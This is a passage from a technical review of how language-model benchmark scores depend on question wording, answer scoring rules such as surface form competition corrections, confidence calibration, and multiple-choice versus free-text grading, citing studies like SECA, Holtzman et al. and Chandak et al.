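Average accuracy stays steady because answers change in both directions. GPT-4.1 answered 309 of 405 questions correctly in their original wording. For 18 of those 309, the most common label across the paraphrases was something other than "correct". For 13 of the 96 questions it had missed, the most common label was "correct". Scored by the most common label, accuracy was therefore 304 of 405, or 75.1%, which is 1.2 points below the original figure, although the result changed for 31 questions.

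Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions changes a model's average score only if one set of wordings is easier for the model than the other. Comparing average scores before and after paraphrasing therefore tests whether the benchmark's original wording gives the model an advantage. The average can stay the same even when many of the model's answers depend on the wording.

The 21% figure is probably too low. If GPT-4.1 was right under at least one wording for 85.7% of the questions and under every wording for 58.5%, then at least 27.2% of its sets must contain both a correct answer and a response that was not correct. Faghih and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, have a larger one, with GPT-4.1's all-wordings accuracy given as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The share of mixed sets is best treated as approximate,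 but whether it is 21% or 27.2%, it is many times larger than the change in average accuracy.

### Do changed answers reveal hidden knowledge?

SimpleQA is a good benchmark for testing Faghih and colleagues' argument that a correct answer to even one wording of a question is evidence of knowledge, because its questions have short, specific answers that are hard to guess.

| Model | Correct in the original wording | Sets with more than one label | Sets with both correct and other answers |
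|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1% | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 32.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 33.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% | 24.2% |

*Results on SimpleQA. The last column is any-wording accuracy minus all-wordings accuracy.*

Qwen 3 1.7B has the most mixed sets in the table, but nearly all of them (about 45 of the 47 points) contain only wrong answers and abstentions, as with its mismatch rate. The last column counts only the sets where a model answered some versions of the question correctly but not others, and it nearly reverses the ranking. By that measure Qwen 3 1.7B changes least and GPT-4.1 changes most, because a rewording can only make a model lose a correct answer that it gives to another version.

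Accuracy also changes partly because rewording affects how often a model declines to answer. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 63.6% on average across wordings. Its correct answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4% of questions, but its wrong answers fell further, from 24.4% to 19.1%, which a user might see as an improvement. The reworded questions seem to have made the model more cautious in general, so describing the lost correct answers simply as a failure of retrieval would be misleading.

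The results for GPT-4.1 are better evidence of hidden knowledge. Of the SimpleQA questions it missed in their original wording, it answered 20.4% correctly under at least one paraphrase. For 7.2% of the missed questions, "correct" was the most common grade across the paraphrases. These are the most convincing cases, because a lucky guess is unlikely to recur under several wordings. For the other two-thirds of the questions it answered correctly at least once, the right answer appeared under a minority of wordings. Some of these answers may be facts that GPT-4.1 can produce only when the question is worded a certain way, while others may be guesses from a short list, such as neighbouring years.

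Asking the original question many times at a temperature above zero could separate these possibilities. If repetition alone produced the right answer as often as paraphrasing did, the new wordings would have no special effect. Faghih and colleagues treat repeated sampling as a separate subject and do not make this comparison.

Their argument is weaker for TruthfulQA, where the gaps are largest. Qwen 3 4B got 35.7% of those questions right in their original wording and 63.0% in at least one wording, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is harder, so the model may know fewer of the answers. But TruthfulQA questions invite a popular misconception, and a model can sometimes be right just by rejecting it, which is much easier to do by chance than giving the correct name or date.

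### Model size and reasoning

Larger models are usually more stable, but the effect depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate between original and majority labels fell from 21.9% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 13.7% for the largest. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had the lowest rate, 9.1%, because it declined to answer 90% of the time. Reasoning before answering lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA for all six sizes, including a drop of about half for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 15.7% to 8.0%. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the rate for four of the six sizes, including the three largest. This makes some sense, since working through a question can expose a misconception but can't supply an obscure date the model never learned. The reasoning runs also cover fewer questions (275 against 388 for the largest model on TruthfulQA), which may account for part of the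 difference. Lunardi and colleagues found less benefit when they prompted ordinary models to reason in steps and took a vote over five attempts. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency across paraphrases dropped by about 7%.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models tended to be more consistent, which gives some reason to expect newer models to be too. But the results for reasoning were mixed, so we can't assume this for questions about obscure facts.

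### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

The paraphrases described so far were written without regard to how a model would respond to them. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, instead searched for rewordings that make a model fail. They started from 347 MMLU questions for which all seven of their models gave the correct option the highest probability. The models were Qwen 2.5 in two sizes (7B and 14B), Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 in two sizes (3B and 8B), GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the search aims at the wrong option that the model considers most likely, and runs in rounds:

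1. GPT-4.1-nano proposes several rewordings of the question.
2. The program keeps any rewording that gives the wrong option a higher probability than the best one found so far.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks the remaining candidates against five conditions. Among other things, each question must entail the other, the new one must not add or omit information, and the right answer must stay the same.
4. The most damaging candidates become the starting points for the next round.

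The search ends when the wrong option's probability passes a set threshold or the search reaches its maximum number of rounds. One of Liang and colleagues' examples changes "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" to "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" The original wordings mostly produced the targeted error in fewer than 10% of cases. The rewordings found by the search produced it much more often in most subjects, though the increase was smaller in subjects that mainly test recall of facts. Longer rewordings with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to produce the error.

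Results of this kind can't be compared directly with the flip rates from ordinary paraphrases. If a model fails on 2% of the acceptable wordings of a question, eight wordings drawn at random will include a failure about 15% of the time, and 200 will include one about 98% of the time. A guided search needs fewer attempts because each round builds on the most damaging wordings from the last. It can therefore show that a harmful wording exists, which matters if someone is trying to make the model fail, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

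Searching also makes errors in the equivalence check more serious. Among random paraphrases, the few that change the question's meaning have little effect on the average. A search for wrong answers tends to select those paraphrases, because a model that answers a changed question correctly may appear to have got the original wrong. Liang and colleagues guard against this by giving the checking model the correct answer, and report strong agreement between their automatic judges and human annotators. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied similar searches to questions about supplied documents and found that models including GPT-5-mini became markedly less faithful to the documents.

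### What a change of wording can explain

Even when deterministic decoding rules out random variation between runs, it is hard to tell which feature of a new wording changed the answer. A typical paraphrase in these studies changes vocabulary, sentence structure and length at once, and some of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases also change the tone. Elazar and colleagues come closer to isolating a single cause by comparing patterns that differ only in word order or tense.

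Besides a general weakness with unfamiliar wording, one possible cause of a fall in average accuracy is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions appeared in the model's training data. A model that had memorised answers to the original questions would do worse on paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak into training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also correctly answer some paraphrased questions that they got wrong in the original wording, which memorisation can't explain. Contamination therefore can't be the only cause of changed answers, but it could still explain why models lose more correct answers than they gain.

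The other possible cause is faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, all 13 models Faghih and colleagues tested lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average across wordings, even though their accuracy on the original questions ranged from 62.7% to 94.9%. Most models lost much less when they were scored on their majority answer across wordings. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on average but only to 93.6% by majority. If about one paraphrase in 20 had changed the problem, this pattern would be expected, because almost every model would get those items wrong and a majority vote would hide the errors. The same pattern could also appear if the paraphrases were sound but the models were sensitive to a few difficult wordings. Checking whether different models fail on the same paraphrases, and having people read those paraphrases, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

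Except for the SECA search, these experiments also record only the model's top answer. When that answer changes, the two answers could have been nearly equally likely, or the new wording could have moved most of the probability from one to the other.

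## When several strings express the same answer

A language model assigns probability to strings, and several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a tester asks, "Which machine has a separate keyboard, mouse and monitor?" and the model gives these probabilities:

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| tablet | 0.25 |
| computer | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.15 |
| desktop | 0.10 |
| all other strings | 0.30 |

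The most probable string is "tablet", which is wrong. But "computer", "PC" and "desktop" all name the correct machine here, and their probabilities add up to 0.45. Sampling at temperature 1 would give one of these three answers almost twice as often as "tablet", whereas greedy decoding would give "tablet" every time if each string is one token.

Each of these strings is a surface form, and surface form competition is the splitting of probability among strings with the same meaning. It can also make an answer look unstable. Suppose rewording the question changes the probabilities of "computer", "PC" and "desktop" to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The top string changes from "tablet" to "computer", although the total is still 0.45 for the computer and 0.25 for the tablet.

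### Correcting for how common a string is

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued that this effect makes multiple-choice tests underestimate what models can do. These tests often compare the log-probabilities of the listed options, and each answer appears in the list as only one string. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" could get a higher probability.

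Their remedy is a score called domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

score = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain prompt) ]

The domain prompt is a short text, such as "the answer is:", that fits the type of task but leaves out the question. The score therefore measures how much the question raises a string's probability above its usual level in that type of task. Holtzman and colleagues included a domain prompt because the models' estimates for a string without context varied wildly.

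The table applies the score to the computer example with two invented sets of domain probabilities.

| String | P given question | Domain P, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Domain P, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablet | 0.25 | 0.010 | 3.22 | 0.010 | 3.22 |
| computer | 0.20 | 0.004 | 3.91 | 0.016 | 2.53 |
| PC | 0.15 | 0.003 | 3.91 | 0.012 | 2.53 |
| desktop | 0.10 | 0.002 | 3.91 | 0.008 | 2.53 |

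In case 1, the question makes "tablet" 25 times more probable and each word for a computer 50 times more probable, so the right answer scores higher whichever of the three words the test lists. In case 2, the words for a computer are four times as probable after the domain prompt as in case 1, so the question makes them only 12.5 times more probable, and "tablet" scores higher. The result changes even though the words for a computer have a total probability of 0.45 in both cases, because the score never adds up the synonyms.

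The probability of "computer" is the probability of the concept (0.45) times the word's share of the concept (0.20/0.45, or 44%). If the word has the same share after the domain prompt, as it does in both cases, the division cancels the share, and the score equals the concept's probability given the question divided by its probability given the domain prompt. The score can therefore remove the disadvantage of having many synonyms, but it also penalises answers that are common in the domain.

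Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. The score is lower for an answer that fits many questions, because the model gives such an answer a high probability before it sees any particular question. They found no general reason to expect the score to pick the same answer as adding up the probabilities of the synonyms.

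### How well the score worked

Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on four sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-3, using 16 test sets and no solved examples in the prompt. They compared it with the raw probability of each option and with the average log-probability per token, which offsets the disadvantage of longer answers. The new score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. The table shows some results for the largest GPT-3 model.

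| Test set | Raw probability | Average per token | Domain-conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

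Dividing each answer's probability by its domain probability, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by almost 25 points but lowered it by 10 points on ARC-Easy. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases that are probable even without the question, and the division removes that advantage. In HellaSwag, many wrong endings are on topic but oddly written, and the division removes some of the evidence that they are odd.

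These results show that the score often helps, but not that it helps by correcting for synonyms. To test that explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. The original version compares how probable "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" are after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The model now scores the same string both times, so different strings no longer compete.

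In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable (assuming natural logarithms). In the reversed version, the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 after either time, as intended.

Across the whole test set, the evidence is weaker. With raw probabilities, reversing the questions raised accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.7 points. On the original questions, the domain-conditional score was on average 2.9 points more accurate than raw probability. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the other scoring rules do worse, but reversing the questions, which removes competition directly, recovered only about a quarter of that gain. Some reversed sentences are less natural, which may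 have hidden part of the benefit. All the scoring rules that use the question gave identical results on the reversed version, but this isn't further evidence, because dividing both scores by the same number can't change which is higher.

### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition directly. For each option, they take the total probability of all strings with that meaning, subtract the probability of the listed string, and add up the differences:

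competition = Σ [ P(all strings meaning the option | question) − P(listed string | question) ]

If the options are "tablet" and "computer", and "tablet" has no synonyms, the competition is (0.25 − 0.25) + (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.25. In practice, a tester rarely knows every string that could express an option. But the missing synonyms can't have more probability than the model gives to strings outside the list. This limits how much they could change the result:

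competition cannot change the prediction if 1 − P(all listed options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose a question has two answer options, and a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 goes to strings that aren't options. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45, so competition between synonyms can't have changed the prediction.

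With "tablet" at 0.25 and "computer" at 0.20, the gap is 0.05 and the probability outside the list is 0.55, so the bound doesn't rule out competition. Adding the synonyms does reverse the ranking in this case. But the same figures could also arise without competition, so they don't establish it. If the 0.55 belonged to "typewriter" and "I don't know", no synonyms would be missing and "tablet" would still be the model's preferred option.

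The bound also assumes that no option begins with another, as "200" begins with "2", because a string's probability includes the probabilities of all longer strings that start with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues found this problem in at most 24 of the 1,140 questions they took from MMLU.

### Moving probability onto the options

A tester can reduce competition between strings that express the same answer by listing the options in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models with the question alone, with the options added as text, and with lettered options where the model had to answer with a letter. The table shows the results on MMLU with one solved example in the prompt. Random guessing would score about 25%.

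| Model | Probability on options, question only | Probability on options, lettered | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 2.5% | 97.9% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 curie (base) | 2.6% | 98.5% | 34.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 4.4% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 97.6% | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 99.4% | 34.2% | 54.3% |
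| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 65.3% |

The bound ruled out an effect of competition for fewer than 4% of the questions when the prompt contained only the question, and for 78% to 100% when it also contained lettered options. Yet with the options added, only the two strongest models gained 18 to 20 points in accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed for two others and fell almost to chance for OPT 30B and curie.

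Trouble with letters does not fully explain the losses. OPT 30B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 57.4% to 35.4% when the prompt listed the options as text, even though the model still scored full answers instead of letters. The same change raised FLAN-T5's accuracy from 69.0% to 87.8%, but its training had included CommonsenseQA.

A further test on MMLU, without solved examples, helps to explain why accuracy does not always rise with the probability on the options. When the prompt listed the options without the question, an average of 67% of the probability fell on them. Adding the question to a prompt raised this figure by about 3 points on average, but raised accuracy by about 12. The list mostly affects which strings the model is likely to produce, while the question does more to separate right options from wrong ones.

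These experiments show that putting more probability on the options is not enough to improve accuracy. They don't rule out that competition did harm when the prompt contained only the question, because the bound almost never applied there. Listing the options also changes the task, since the model can compare them and may be distracted by the wrong ones.

The domain-conditional score helped most when the prompt didn't list the options. With one solved example, it raised davinci's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.0% to 58.1%. But it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 52.9% when the prompt included lettered options. The lettered options made competition between equivalent strings nearly impossible, so the correction had little to fix and could still penalise common answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction without listed options for base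 models, and listing lettered options without the correction for instruction-tuned models.

### Testing base models today

Competition between strings still matters in tests of base models, especially small ones, because they often can't answer reliably with a letter. Developers instead have them score each full answer after the question, a format known as cloze. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, 2026) compared ways of scoring 26 models with two billion parameters, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and three models with seven to nine billion. They looked for scores that rise during training, clearly exceed chance, and rank models consistently from one stage to the next.

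Qian and colleagues then compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in one choice and counted how often each choice gave the better result. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons for the small models and 61% for the larger ones, while lettered options won 20% and 38%. A correction that divides by an answer's prior probability, like the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed, won 66% of comparisons for the small models but only 17% for the larger ones when the measure was the scores' distance from chance. When the measure was whether scores rose with training, the correction won just 18% even for the small models. Qian and colleagues treat the differences between small and larger models as suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

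The choice of set-up can change which model looks best. Two set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. However, the set-ups differed in format, correction, metric and how they combined scores, so the difference in rankings can't be attributed to surface form competition alone.

Published scores are hard to compare for the same reason. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, lists ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral 7B that range from 54.9% to 78.6%. The highest score comes from having the model pick a lettered option, and the others come from ranking answer strings. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows the standard by choosing a correction for each test set. It divides each answer's probability by its prior probability for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but only adjusts for length on ARC-Easy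 and HellaSwag. These choices match the GPT-3 results, where the domain-conditional score helped on the first three test sets and hurt on the other two.

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models can also mix scoring methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options by log-probability for open-weight models, but uses written replies for closed models because their probabilities are unavailable. The two methods can give different results even for the same model. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), small models trained to write the correct label were consistently less accurate when the test ranked the answer strings instead.

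### Confidence in an answer

The same problem affects confidence estimates based on a model's probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time, and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. Its most probable reply has a probability of 0.50, but the three replies together give Paris a probability of 0.95, which is the model's confidence in that answer. A common baseline, which *BaseCal* (2026) includes, averages the token probabilities of a single reply, so the result depends partly on how many good ways there are to phrase the answer.

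Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define confidence as the sum of the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. They estimate it in three steps:

1. The model answers each question 50 times at temperature 1.
2. A program groups the replies by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching is not enough.
3. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's confidence in that answer.

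A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning it is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could improve its predictions by lowering the probability of every string that expresses its preferred answer. Training should remove such errors if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

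Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, so summing over synonyms doesn't make every model's confidence reliable. For base models, the result suggests that the probabilities carry information about answers as well as phrasing. But the study changed the style of the reply, not the wording of the question, so it doesn't show whether the total probability for "Paris" would stay the same if the question were reworded.

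Some questions have several correct answers with different meanings. If a model asked to name a Scottish city outputs "Edinburgh" 45% of the time and "Glasgow" 40% of the time, it may have high confidence that both are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all sufficiently likely answers. Adding them would be a mistake for the question of where Anne Redpath died, because "Edinburgh" and "London" can't both be correct.

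### Grading the meaning of a written answer

Synonyms outside the list of options no longer take probability from the listed answer when the model writes its own answer and a grader accepts any wording with the right meaning. "Computer", "PC" and "desktop" then all count as correct. This may be one reason why Hua and colleagues found steadier results when a second language model judged written replies.

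However, grading by meaning can't correct a wrong answer that the decoding rule has already chosen. In the computer example, greedy decoding still outputs the wrong answer, "tablet". To find the answer with the highest total probability, the tester has to sample many replies and group them by meaning before choosing one. The right answer should then get about 45% of the replies, against 25% for "tablet".

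Another approach is to change the training. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) trains models with a loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) based on the total probability of a word and its synonyms in context. In the computer example, counting only "computer" gives a loss of −log 0.20, or 1.61, while counting all three words gives −log 0.45, or 0.80. Moving probability from "PC" to "computer" doesn't change the second loss, which falls only when the three words take probability from other answers. This pushes the model towards the right concept, but a test that ranks single strings could still put "tablet" first.

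## Multiple choice compared with free text

A model asked which city Anne Redpath died in might write "Aberdeen" in free text but choose Edinburgh when the options are London, Edinburgh, Glasgow and Paris. Suppose it gives "Aberdeen" a probability of 0.35, "Edinburgh" 0.30 and "Glasgow" 0.15. With greedy decoding, it writes "Aberdeen" in free text. It chooses Edinburgh in the multiple-choice version because Aberdeen is not an option and Edinburgh is the most probable of the four cities listed.

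### How the formats can disagree about one fact

To write an answer, a model has to recall the right name, whereas in multiple choice it only has to recognize the name among the options. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) measures the two effects separately in pruned models, from which developers have removed some of the parameters. As a share of the accuracy each format could lose, pruning caused a loss of 21% when the model wrote an answer unaided, 10% when it wrote an answer with the candidates in view, and 5% in multiple choice. Showing the model the candidates therefore removed most of the extra loss in written answers compared with multiple choice, even though the model still had to write.

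A model can also find the right option by eliminating others. Suppose it recalls 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. Guessing at random among four options raises its score to 55%. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it scores 70%, although it still recalls only 40%.

A model can sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items.

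| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which seem to have made the right answer easier to spot, though the model tested, Qwen3-4B, had been trained to look for clues. Without that training, it scored 23% from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model that also sees the question may not use such shortcuts.

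Some recent models can beat guessing from the options alone, without any special training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models were given only the answer options for 400 Ukrainian legal questions. Under one version of the prompt, they scored 31%, 49% and 24%, where guessing would give 25%. Rewording the instruction in five ways changed each model's score by only three to six points. This success can involve real knowledge, since a model that knows the law may be able to infer the question from the options.

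Multiple choice also forces a model to choose another answer when its own is not listed. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often work out an answer first, then start again or go through the options one by one if it isn't there. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculated a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest option. Accuracy was 12 to 27 points higher with options than without, after a correction for guessing and the removal of questions with faulty answer keys.

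Multiple choice can also cause errors. A model may choose a wrong option that it would never have given in free text, or it may find the right answer but print the wrong letter.

### Average scores and individual questions

As with rewording, a difference in average score doesn't show how many answers changed. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in multiple choice and 45 in free text, its results differ on at least 15 questions. They could differ on as many as 95, if the model got only five questions right in both formats.

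*From Small to Large* (2026) measured the average difference in accuracy between the two formats. Twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without options, and all did significantly worse without them. McNemar's test, used to check significance, compares the number of questions a model gets right only with options to the number it gets right only without them. The fall in accuracy depends on the difference between these counts, so 400 and 100 would produce the same fall as 310 and 10, although many more results change in the first case. The gap between small and large models was also smaller with options than in free text.

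Liu and colleagues also measured agreement on individual questions. GLM4-9B solved 47.7% of their items as multiple choice, 62.6% as true/false statements, 26.6% as open questions and 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank sentences. It solved 12.1% in all four formats, so it failed in at least one other format on about half of the items it solved as fill-in-the-blank sentences. If the formats differed only in difficulty, it would have solved 24.8% in all four, because every item solved in the hardest format would also be solved in the easier ones.

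Faulty rewrites account for some of this. Annotators judged that about 8% of the rewritten questions didn't preserve the intended answer and about 9% left out something needed to answer them. These faults can't explain why the larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the same items in all four formats, more than twice the smaller model's share.

### Grading free text by answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend replacing multiple choice with answer matching. As in Hua and colleagues' procedure, a second model checks each written reply against the reference answer, but here the model being tested never sees the options. Because the second model has the reference answer, it doesn't have to work out for itself whether the reply is correct.

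To compare methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table compares six methods with a rule-based check of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers to hard MATH problems.

| Method | Scott's π |
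|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option string after the question | 0.07 |

The first three methods grade the written answer, so their values measure how well they grade. The last three use a separate response to the same problem, and their low values show that answering a problem correctly in one format was a poor guide to answering it correctly in the other.

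Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching on the written answers. But at those accuracies, an agreement of π = 0.43 implies that the two methods gave different results on roughly 28% of the problems.

No program can reliably check answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so people graded replies from four leading models. The best answer matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and the stronger ones usually erred by accepting wrong replies. Multiple-choice results also agreed poorly with the human grades.

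These results cover only questions that make sense without answer options. For example, "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" has several good answers without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond that both annotators considered specific and that had a single correct answer. This filtering removed more than half of the questions and increased the share from science and mathematics.

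On the remaining questions, switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the rankings of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Some commercial models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, possibly because their developers had optimised them for conversation. Answer matching could wrongly give a model credit for a vague reply or for listing several answers, but the study did not test this.

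### News questions put to commercial chatbots

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that search the web before answering. Their main test used 2,100 five-option questions about BBC stories published over two weeks in February 2026. On 6 April they also asked a single day's questions as both multiple choice and free text. Three language models graded the free-text answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

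Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and 70.2% to 71.1% in free text, depending on the grader. The gap was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini. These are percentage points, although the paper prints them as percentages. Relative to the multiple-choice score, the systems' combined accuracy fell by 18% to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro's figure comes from only 100 questions in four languages, not including Hindi, the language in which every system did worst in the main test.

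All three graders ranked the six systems in the same order as multiple choice did. This is consistent with the changes in ranking that Chandak and colleagues found, because six systems with widely spaced scores have fewer chances to change places than 17 systems do.

Blind guessing explains little of the gap. If the systems had guessed at random among five options whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 86.9% would mean they knew 83.6% of the answers, far more than they got right in free text. If they had always narrowed the choice to two options before guessing, the same score would mean they knew 73.8%, which is close to the free-text result. Ruling out wrong options could therefore account for most of the gap, though the data don't show that it did.

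Some of the gap may come from systems declining to answer. The graders counted free-text replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect, whereas the multiple-choice prompt asked for a letter. A system that declines to answer in free text and then picks the right option hasn't contradicted itself.

Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions in both formats, but reported the difference in average accuracy, not how many results changed in each direction. Given those averages, the results could have differed between formats for anywhere from 16% to about 42% of the pairs.

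Two replies from the main test show that the multiple-choice format can hide an error or introduce one. When asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 worked out about 6,050 per 100,000 people and chose the nearest option, 6,240, which was correct. In the other reply, it correctly said that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but gave A as its final answer.

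Because these systems search the web, the gap is weak evidence about what the models have stored. The options may help a system decide what to search for or choose between conflicting sources. With search turned off, the systems still answered 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions correctly. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge and informed inference, and some of the correct answers must be luck, since guessing would get 20% right.

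### Formats that suit different tasks

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares two multiple-choice formats, choosing a letter and cloze, which scores the text of each option. Neither is free text, because the answer comes from the listed options. The table shows average accuracy over 22 models, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Test set | Choosing a letter | Cloze |
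|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Answering with a letter worked better for questions that require comparing the options, and cloze worked better for continuing a text. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze is closer to how the models were pretrained. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

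These are average differences, but the study also trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question, using cases where one format had worked better than the other. On average, the classifier beat the better single format by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, but did 1.2 points worse on MMLU. When it was trained instead on people's judgements of which format suited a question, average accuracy fell on eight of nine test sets.

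The gains may be inflated because Lee and colleagues list the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn to pick whichever format was likely to produce it. The result on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, looks suspicious for this reason. The classifier raised Qwen3 0.6B from 52.9% to 81.2%, well above the 71.3% of the much larger Qwen3 8B. Even two independent random guesses per question would score 75% if someone who knew the answers always chose the correct guess when there was one.

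### Does a model endorse its own answer?

Generator-validator consistency is how often a model accepts an answer it has just produced. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but then called "7+8=15" false (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*).

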